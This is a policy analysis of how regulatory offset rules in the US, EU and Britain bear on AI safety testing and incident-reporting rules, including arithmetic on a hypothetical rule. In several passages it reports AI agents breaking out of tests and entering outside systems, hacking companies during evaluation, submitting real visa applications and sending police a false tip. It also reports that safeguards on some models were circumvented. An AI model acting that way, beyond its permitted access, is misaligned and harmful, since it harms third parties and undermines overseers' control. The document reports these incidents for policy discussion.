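The ten-for-one order would probably not stop an AI safety rule that the White House wanted. In fiscal 2025 agencies recorded enough removals and savings to cover such a rule many times over, and the officials who enforce the order can waive it. The bigger obstacles arise before the order would apply, because as of December 2026 no federal agency has clear legal power to require safety tests of general-purpose AI models, and the administration prefers voluntary commitments to rules.

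### Who could require tests or incident reports?

The government's main AI evaluators work at a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST writes standards but doesn't regulate, so the centre depends on developers' cooperation. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what work the centre still does (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

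Some regulators have powers over particular products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, makes companies report crashes that involve automated driving systems. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a study and sue them over deceptive claims. Neither agency can impose a general duty to test AI models before release.

Similarly, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no federal law that clearly requires a developer to report that its AI agent has broken out of a test and entered someone else's computers. Prosecutors would also struggle, because the main federal hacking law applies to those who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and when an AI agent acts alone it is hard to show that any person did.

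The closest thing to a legal power is in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to check that industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department used it in January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies developing the most powerful AI models. That September the department proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). It would have required developers to report every quarter on their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results, including any tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself.

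Any rule based on the same Act would probably share the proposal's limits. The proposal would have required companies to report the results of tests they had run, but not to run any. Commerce justified the requirement by the needs of the defence industry and promised to keep the reports confidential. Congress also has to renew most of the Act's powers every few years. The Act therefore gives Commerce a fairly good basis for requiring incident reports but a poor one for requiring tests.

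The Commerce Department never finished the rule. It was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, and the department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 does not list the rule. The revocation came 11 days before the ten-for-one order, so a shortage of offsets can't explain why the government abandoned its most developed AI reporting rule.

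### What federal agencies did instead

Since then, Commerce's work on AI rules has mostly concerned exports. The White House has handled safety through voluntary arrangements:

| Date | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Proposed quarterly reports from AI developers | Commerce never finished it |
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule, which set licence requirements for exporting advanced AI chips | Commerce does not enforce it and plans to rescind it |
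| March 2026 | Draft rule requiring US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world | Commerce withdrew it during White House review |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409, on government testing of the most capable models | Voluntary |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies on audits and internal controls | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December |

The two export rules show that the published rulebook may reveal little about policy. Commerce announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in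 effect. Commerce gave no reason for withdrawing the March draft, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said only that discussions of the draft had been preliminary.

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the current basis for federal testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are so good at hacking that they count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but stresses how much machinery it creates, including the NSA's classified tests. The White House said on 3 August that it had completed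 the framework, but it did not publish the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Some officials had earlier compared the plan to a Food and Drug Administration for AI. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only denies that the order creates such a power, so an agency that had the power from Congress would keep it. Tech Policy Press reads the clause more broadly, as explicitly forbidding the FDA approach. Even on the narrower reading, a Commerce official who read the order would be unlikely to think the White House wanted a proposal for mandatory testing.

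### The arithmetic of a hypothetical AI rule

Suppose that Commerce did have the power and wrote a rule requiring developers to test their most capable models before release and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Suppose also that the rule covered ten developers and cost each of them $5 million a year. These figures are invented, but they allow a test of the offset requirement. The total is $50 million a year, which OIRA's usual method converts to a present value:

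$50 million ÷ 0.07 = $714 million

If developers started paying in 2027, OIRA's adjustment to 2024 values would reduce this to about $583 million.

The rule costs $50 million a year, half the amount that makes a rule significant on economic grounds. OIRA would probably call it significant anyway, because the first federal testing requirement for general-purpose AI would raise novel policy issues. Commerce would then need ten removals, even if it made the rule cheaper. A version that required only incident reports and cost $5 million a year would need $71 million in savings, but it would still need ten removals unless OIRA exempted it.

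OIRA's accounts for fiscal 2025 show how different departments would have coped. The table includes the four departments with roles in the June order's testing framework, and the Federal Trade Commission:

| Body issuing the rule | Removals in fiscal 2025 | New rules these would cover | Savings ($ million) | Times the savings would cover the AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
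| War | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeland Security | 32 | 3 | 47,717 | 67 |
| Treasury | 118 | 11 | 128,571 | 180 |
| Whole government | 646 | 64 | 211,766 | 296 |

Agencies issued only five regulatory actions that year, so they needed just 50 of the 646 removals.

Commerce was one removal short of the ten it needed for a new rule, but that would be easy to fix. Five of its nine removals came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which manages fisheries. Commerce expected that agency to finish about 14 more in fiscal 2026, which would bring the department's total to at least 23, enough for two new rules. Relaxing fishing rules could therefore make room for a rule on AI testing.

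The savings would be harder for Commerce to find, because it would have to save $714 million from the fishing rules, and OIRA recorded no savings from the nine removals in fiscal 2025. The Director of the Office of Management and Budget could solve this by giving Commerce a cost allowance of at least $714 million for the year. OIRA said the allowances would take account of actions required by law, so a rule ordered by Congress would have a good case for one.

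Homeland Security would not need such help. It has the savings, though the chemical-security entries behind them may be doubtful, and it includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already handles reports of cyberattacks. The offset requirement would be an obstacle mainly because the government's AI testers work in a department with a poor offset balance. Congress could avoid this by giving the job to a different department.

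Revisions could be a more lasting problem. In 2024 Commerce expected to update the technical conditions of its reporting rule as AI advanced. Under the ten-for-one order, each update that added costs and counted as significant would need another ten removals and more savings. Five annual updates of this kind would need 50 removals. An agency could limit this by making small updates that OIRA considered minor, but it might also put off larger ones. Britain's fire safety guidance went out of date in a similar way, although offsets were only part of the reason.

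### Is arithmetic or permission the tighter limit?

A federal AI safety rule would depend more on White House support than on offsets. Commerce has too few offsets, but the OMB Director can fix that by approving a transfer, setting a generous allowance or granting an exemption. The Director can also keep a rule off the Unified Agenda even if the agency has hundreds of spare removals, so a rule the White House opposes has almost no way through.

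When the White House announced the September accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). No federal official in the accounts of these decisions mentions a lack of offsets.

The offset order could still have crowded out an AI rule without leaving any record. British officials never asked for an exemption for fire guidance because they assumed they would not get one, and Commerce staff could have dropped an AI rule for the same reason. But the reporting rule lost its basis before the offset order existed, and the administration has given other reasons for avoiding mandatory rules, so revoking the ten-for-one order probably would not lead to an AI safety rule.

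### Getting round the order with a statute

Congress could help an AI rule by requiring an agency to write it by a fixed date, but that would only postpone the ten removals and the $714 million in savings.

Alternatively, Congress could put the duties in the statute itself. The ten-for-one order binds agencies, not Congress, so a law that directly required developers to report incidents would need no offsets. It would also last longer than any other option, because a later president could not repeal it. But only Congress could amend it, so a definition of an incident that proved too narrow might stay in place for years.

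Congress has started on both approaches but finished neither. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September 2026, would impose mandatory requirements, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In June, members of both parties had circulated a discussion draft of a federal AI framework. Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January and have to be reintroduced.

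The new Congress looks more favourable. Democrats won both houses in November, and WilmerHale expects AI to be near the top of the agenda, with more hearings, subpoenas and bills. But the firm counts 256 Democrats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with some races apparently undecided, which is well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. A testing law would therefore need support from the president or a large group of Republicans, and either might insist on overriding state laws in return.

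### National security exemptions and waivers

A rule covered by the national security exemption would not need offsets. In October the White House's AI task force called incident reporting a national security obligation, which could support a claim to the exemption. But a binding rule that goes through public comment cannot use the exemption, so the 2024 reporting proposal would not have qualified, even though it was based on defence law. Commerce intends to issue its replacement for the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments, so that rule has a better chance of qualifying.

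An AI rule that relied on this exemption could cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and model theft, but it would be hard to include harm to children from chatbots, or the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The rule would also be easier to challenge in court, since a company could argue that officials had no good cause to skip public comment.

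Commerce has an even quicker method for exports. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence, covering the Mythos and Fable models. Mills reports that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Commerce's undersecretary for export controls said such letters need no formal sign-off from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, according to S&P Global. The letter was binding, and Commerce could send it without writing a rule, but it applied only to one company's exports and set no general standard for other developers.

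A waiver would preserve the whole rule, which would then bind developers as firmly as any other regulation. But a president who kept the ten-for-one order could later repeal it, which would count as one removal and provide up to $714 million in savings towards other rules. The repeal would need its own legal justification, but an expensive AI rule whose benefits were hard to quantify would be an attractive target.

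### Voluntary standards and procurement

Voluntary standards need no offsets as long as companies are free to ignore them, and they are much faster to set up than a federal rule. The White House announced its accord on 29 September, and by early December the companies had agreed on dates. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. A federal rule begun in September would hardly have reached a proposal by then.

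The accord was reached quickly, but its force and coverage are limited. President Trump has called it "morally binding", but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They cover six companies, any of which could drop them after a change of management or president, and other developers could ignore them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The task force may let the industry go further and set up its own standards body, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

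Voluntary commitments can still have legal effects. A company that advertised an audit it never commissioned could face a deception claim. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments, and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Lawyers at Taft expect that taking part in the government's testing framework may become normal for the industry (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, 2026). That would extend the framework beyond its first participants, but developers could still refuse.

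The government could also make safety tests a condition of its contracts. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" used contract terms to set requirements for the models that federal agencies buy. A clause in a single contract would avoid rulemaking, but a government-wide clause would probably need offsets. OIRA has previously treated procurement policy as regulation, crediting the Department of Veterans Affairs with removals for cancelling procurement memos. The body that writes the government-wide purchasing rules recorded no removals in fiscal 2025.

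A contract binds only companies that want the government's business, and only until it ends. It would also normally cover the product the government buys, but several of the 2026 incidents happened while developers or outside laboratories were still testing a model. To prevent such cases, a clause would need to cover the developer's own testing, and a company with plenty of private customers could refuse it.

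### Why state laws fall outside the order

The ten-for-one order applies only to federal agencies. A state legislature can pass an AI safety law without removing anything, and its cost never enters OIRA's accounts, even if the same ten developers have to pay it. Three states have done so:

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
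| New York's RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |

These are the main binding reporting duties that US AI developers face, but they cover less than their deadlines suggest. Fischer and Presta write that all three laws use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, and that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A federal statute would have the same gap if Congress copied the states' definition.

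State laws could also make a federal rule cheaper to offset. Suppose each of the ten companies already spent $4 million of the $5 million a year to comply with state requirements. If OIRA accepted state law as the starting point, a federal rule with the same content would add only $10 million a year in total, or about $143 million in present value, though Commerce would still need ten removals.

A federal rule that replaced the state laws with a weaker standard might need no offsets. If Congress let an agency override the states, the agency could argue that a single weaker standard saved developers money, and label its rule deregulatory. The order would then favour a federal AI rule that reduced overall protection.

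The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. One attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so a later order from President Trump created an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury (2026). That law does not deal with dangerous capabilities or rogue agents, so a federal victory might leave the three safety laws standing. The bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 would directly block some state AI laws for a time while setting up a federal framework.

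If Congress overrode the state laws and left the details of the federal framework to an agency, the ten-for-one order would matter much more. State duties on developers would end at once, while the federal rule replacing them would still need a place on the Agenda, ten existing rules to remove and a cost allowance. Congress could prevent the gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal rule took effect.

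### Have the 2026 incidents changed federal rulemaking?

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly entered outside systems without permission, and their developers were often slow to tell anyone. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. An Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a visa form found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August.

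The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, responded quickly to the visa case. In October it told developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force named no penalties or means of enforcement. Companies have good reason to comply when the instruction comes from officials who control export licences and contracts, though this pressure works best on companies that need something from the government.

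At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on the risks of AI, including "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

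The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent compromises its operator's safeguards by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. This definition is much broader than the one in the state laws because it applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near misses, tamper-resistant logs and analysis of what went wrong.

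These documents contain much of what an agency would need to write a mandatory reporting rule. It would mainly have to add a legal basis, deadlines and penalties. Making the practices compulsory would also bring them under the ten-for-one order, because they would then impose costs on developers.

So far the task force has leaned towards encouraging companies to report incidents. In November its members discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which drew on Reuters. The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. Limiting liability may make reports more candid, because companies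 otherwise risk giving evidence to regulators and plaintiffs. But companies that chose not to report would still face no federal penalty.

The incidents have changed what the White House asks of developers, but no agency has proposed a rule. The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. If the task force recommends a binding rule, an agency will need a legal basis and either an entry in the next Unified Agenda or the Director's written approval before it has to find offsets.

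## How would new AI safety rules fare in the European Union and Britain?

Cost-cutting rules in the EU and Britain would obstruct a new AI safety rule less than the American ten-for-one order does, because officials there count only the cost of paperwork. A duty to test or secure an AI model would need few or no matching savings. Other pressures have still held AI rules back. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months, mainly because technical standards were late and companies wanted more time. The British government has not introduced an AI bill.

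### Did one-in, one-out apply to the AI Act?

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it sets stricter duties for higher risks. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the year it began to introduce its one-in, one-out offset rule. The Commission was still piloting that rule when Renda wrote in 2022, so the Act probably needed no offsets.

An offset account would have missed the AI Act's most important safety duties anyway, because the Commission calculates offsets from its own proposals, before lawmakers amend them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models, which covers large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs.

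Estimates of the Act's compliance cost do not show how much the Commission would have had to offset, because compliance normally includes technical work and the Commission offsets only the administrative part. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, quotes a compliance cost of €319,000, which it attributes to the Commission's original impact assessment, and one of €600,000 from a 2025 study that the German AI Association helped to publish. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in a written answer in January 2025 (European Commission, *Parliamentary question*) that the Act already limited administrative costs and left the vast majority of AI systems outside its main obligations.

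The Commission did apply one-in, one-out to a related proposal, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, reproduces the draft accounts. Officials expected liability insurance premiums to rise by between €5.35 million and €16.1 million a year. They classed this as an adjustment cost and entered "n/a" for administrative costs to offset.

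The proposal therefore needed no offsets, although the board told officials to explain why it would not add significant administrative costs. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

### What the digital omnibus changed

Besides offsetting the cost of new rules, the European Commission has promised to cut the existing administrative burden by at least 25 percent, and by at least 35 percent for small and medium-sized firms, before its term ends in 2029. In November 2025 it proposed a package of cuts to digital law. *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (European Commission, 2025) estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Commission, 2025) projects savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million from the changes to the AI Act alone.

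An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The European Parliament approved the AI omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The EU published it on 24 July (law firm Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), nine days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

Those rules cover AI in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones these rules but keeps more of the Act's smaller duties than the Commission had wanted:

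| Duty | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, due in August 2026 | Start once standards or guidance are ready, with a latest date | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, due in August 2027 | The same, with a longer transition | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | No general duty on firms | Firms must support literacy but need not ensure a sufficient level |
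| Registering systems that the provider judges not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with less information |
| Plan for monitoring systems after sale | Voluntary guidance instead of a binding template | The same, with guidance due by September 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Comply by February 2027 | Comply by December 2026 |

The new law changes more than dates and forms. An AI component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only assists the user or improves performance does not qualify, so whether a component counts depends largely on how its provider describes it. The law also moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main system, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

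A grace period may also weaken the new start dates. A firm that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling identical units without complying until it significantly changes the design. Firms therefore have a reason to launch products early.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the omnibus mostly gave Brussels more time, with changes that are more cosmetic than real. That fairly describes the shorter registration form, but a job applicant may go another 16 months without the Act's protection against a faulty screening system.

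The Commission published no full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. The Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus* criticises the wider package for this and calls the savings estimates one-sided, an objection similar to the main complaint about offset accounts. Postponing the rules saves firms money in the meantime but also allows any harm the rules would have prevented during that time. A full assessment would have had to weigh the savings against the harm.

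Parliament and the Council also used the omnibus to add a safety rule. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because their providers have not taken reasonable precautions, such as filters or training the model to refuse. Most of the cost of complying is technical work, so a tally of administrative costs would include little of it.

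### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

Lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because standards and national authorities were late. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had finished only one of the standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. The standards were already late when the Commission proposed the omnibus.

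Businesses also pressed for more time. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that 77.5 percent of the companies developing AI that answered one consultation (only about 62 companies) called the timetable and the missing standards their main difficulty. Consumer groups and some standards bodies replied that a slower timetable would discourage firms from investing in compliance. Trade unions and other nonprofits warned against lowering the Act's protection.

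Competitiveness policy made the Commission more receptive to the companies. EU heads of government called for simpler rules in March, June and October 2025. The Commission also cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy as evidence that accumulating rules had sometimes hurt firms.

Neither the Commission nor the lawmakers cited one-in, one-out as a reason for the changes. The burden-reduction target is a likelier influence, because it gives officials a reason to look for forms to cut. It could help explain the changes to registration and monitoring, but it explains the change to the AI literacy duty less well, since firms meet that duty mainly by training people. It explains the postponement poorly, because the postponement covers human oversight and robustness as well as documentation.

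Late standards do not fully explain the postponement either, because the EU went ahead without them for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It relied on a voluntary code of practice, which shows companies how they can comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

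The two sets of rules differ in ways that partly justify the different treatment. Only a few companies make the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them directly. The high-risk rules cover many more firms and depend on authorities in 27 countries. Lawmakers could still have kept the date and told firms to use the best guidance available, so the postponement was also a political choice.

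The omnibus eases the timetable for thousands of ordinary products, but it keeps, and in places tightens, the EU's control over the largest developers, whose models raise the most serious safety concerns. It gives the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and sets out powers to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

### Britain's 25 percent target

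In March 2025 the British government promised to cut the administrative burden of regulation by 25 percent by the end of the Parliament. HM Treasury's *Technical Annex* (2025) puts the existing burden at £22.4 billion a year and the target at £5.6 billion. Officials calculated the lower end of their range by multiplying the time firms say they spend dealing with regulation by typical pay and the number of employers, and the upper end by updating an estimate from 2010. A quarter of the burden could be anywhere from about £4.8 billion to £6.5 billion across that range, so the target is less precise than it looks.

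The target is net, so any paperwork that new rules add increases the savings departments must find. By October 2025 the government had identified gross savings of £1.5 billion a year, but nobody had independently validated that figure. The National Audit Office reported that the joint Treasury and business department unit running the programme rated progress "off track".

Officials have not divided the £5.6 billion among departments, so a department that wanted an AI law would not have to find its own savings first. Housing officials thought they had to do that for fire guidance under two-out. But a government that is behind on its target has a reason to discourage new paperwork from any department, and no published account would show whether it did.

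In the National Audit Office's example, the cost of a landlord's energy certificate counts as administrative burden, but the cost of insulation installed to meet the standard does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a British law made ten AI developers each spend £4 million a year on testing and security and £1 million on reports and records. The law would cost them £50 million a year, but only £10 million would count, which is less than 0.2 percent of the target. The old one-in, two-out rule would have required £100 million of savings elsewhere.

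This division is less clear for duties that make a company wait. The Treasury counts £106 million a year in administrative savings from quicker planning decisions, a figure based on the interest developers pay on loans to buy land. By the same reasoning, officials could count a longer delay as a burden. The estimated cost of a British law that made a company wait for approval before releasing a model could then be much higher than the cost of its paperwork, since a month's delay might cost the company more than a year of reports.

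Officials treated the savings from exempting small companies from a financial audit as only "partially relevant" to the target. They would probably treat the cost of a law requiring outside experts to audit AI developers the same way.

The target keeps the exemption for building safety that ministers introduced after the Grenfell fire. An AI rule would not qualify, though ministers could add a similar exemption for AI.

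### Where a British AI bill stands

By early December 2026 the UK Parliament had received several calls for AI legislation but no government bill. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, found that existing law is patchy and that no single body coordinates AI regulation. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel MP, called for a single AI regulator and protections covering the entire supply chain.

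Sobel has also proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, comes closer to the technical safety rules that an offset scheme might affect. Responding to the year's incidents with AI agents, the committee of MPs listed ten gaps in British controls, including mandatory incident reporting, evidence of safety before release, independent verification, official access to models and a power to stop dangerous ones.

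On 30 November Burnham said that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

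Burnham's reason for waiting is diplomatic and has no obvious connection to the burden target. Growth policy may matter too, since the human rights committee found that the government had concentrated on AI's economic benefits. The target could have more influence once officials start drafting. The business department leads on regulatory reform and now also covers innovation and science, so it would probably both write the AI bill and be accountable for the paperwork it added.

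Officials may also struggle to say how much of a bill's cost counts against the administrative burden target. Britain's impact assessments use a broader measure of cost than the target does, and the National Audit Office has recommended that future assessments show administrative burden separately. Without that change, opponents of an AI bill could cite its full cost as though all of it counted against the target.

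### Which AI duties are most exposed?

Officials in Brussels and London count roughly the same costs. Applied to the duties that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found missing, their definitions would divide the work approximately like this:

| Duty | Likely to count | Unlikely to count |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Writing the report and keeping the records behind it | Repairing the fault |
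| Giving evidence of safety before release | Compiling the evidence for the regulator | Running the tests and making the model safer |
| Independent verification | Part of the auditor's fee | Correcting what the auditor finds |
| Giving officials access to models | Staff time spent answering their questions | Securing the model against theft |
| Containing models during development | Records of the controls | The controls themselves |
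| Stopping a dangerous model | Correspondence with the regulator | Revenue lost while the model is withdrawn |

Duties to disclose information are the most exposed to offset rules, and governments have tended to ask AI developers for disclosure first. The three American state laws rely heavily on incident reports. In Britain such a duty would count almost in full, while a much more expensive duty to protect a model from theft would hardly count at all. The amounts counted would be small as long as the law covered only a handful of developers.

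A law's effect on the burden target grows quickly with the number of firms it covers. If 200,000 British companies had to keep a list of the AI systems they use, and each spent four hours a year on it at £25 an hour, each would spend only £100. The total would be £20 million, twice the counted cost of the invented law for ten developers. The broad law that the human rights committee wants could therefore make the burden target harder to meet than a narrow law on the most dangerous models would.

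The EU's experience fits this pattern only in part. The Commission proposed to end registration and the general literacy duty, both of which reach well beyond the largest developers. But the largest change was the postponement, which also covered technical requirements that don't count as paperwork. If an offset rule counts only paperwork, the technical work a safety duty requires needs no offset, but companies can still object to its cost and lawmakers can still listen to them.

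Cutting paperwork can also weaken duties that the offset rules do not count. Regulators rarely watch a company run its tests, so they need records to learn whether it ran them and what it found. In the EU, a provider that decides its own system is not high-risk avoids most of the AI Act's requirements. The Commission wanted to stop registering these systems on the grounds that they pose no significant risk, but in most cases only the provider has judged this. Parliament and the Council kept the register, which they called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The authorities can therefore still see which providers have exempted themselves and ask for their reasons.
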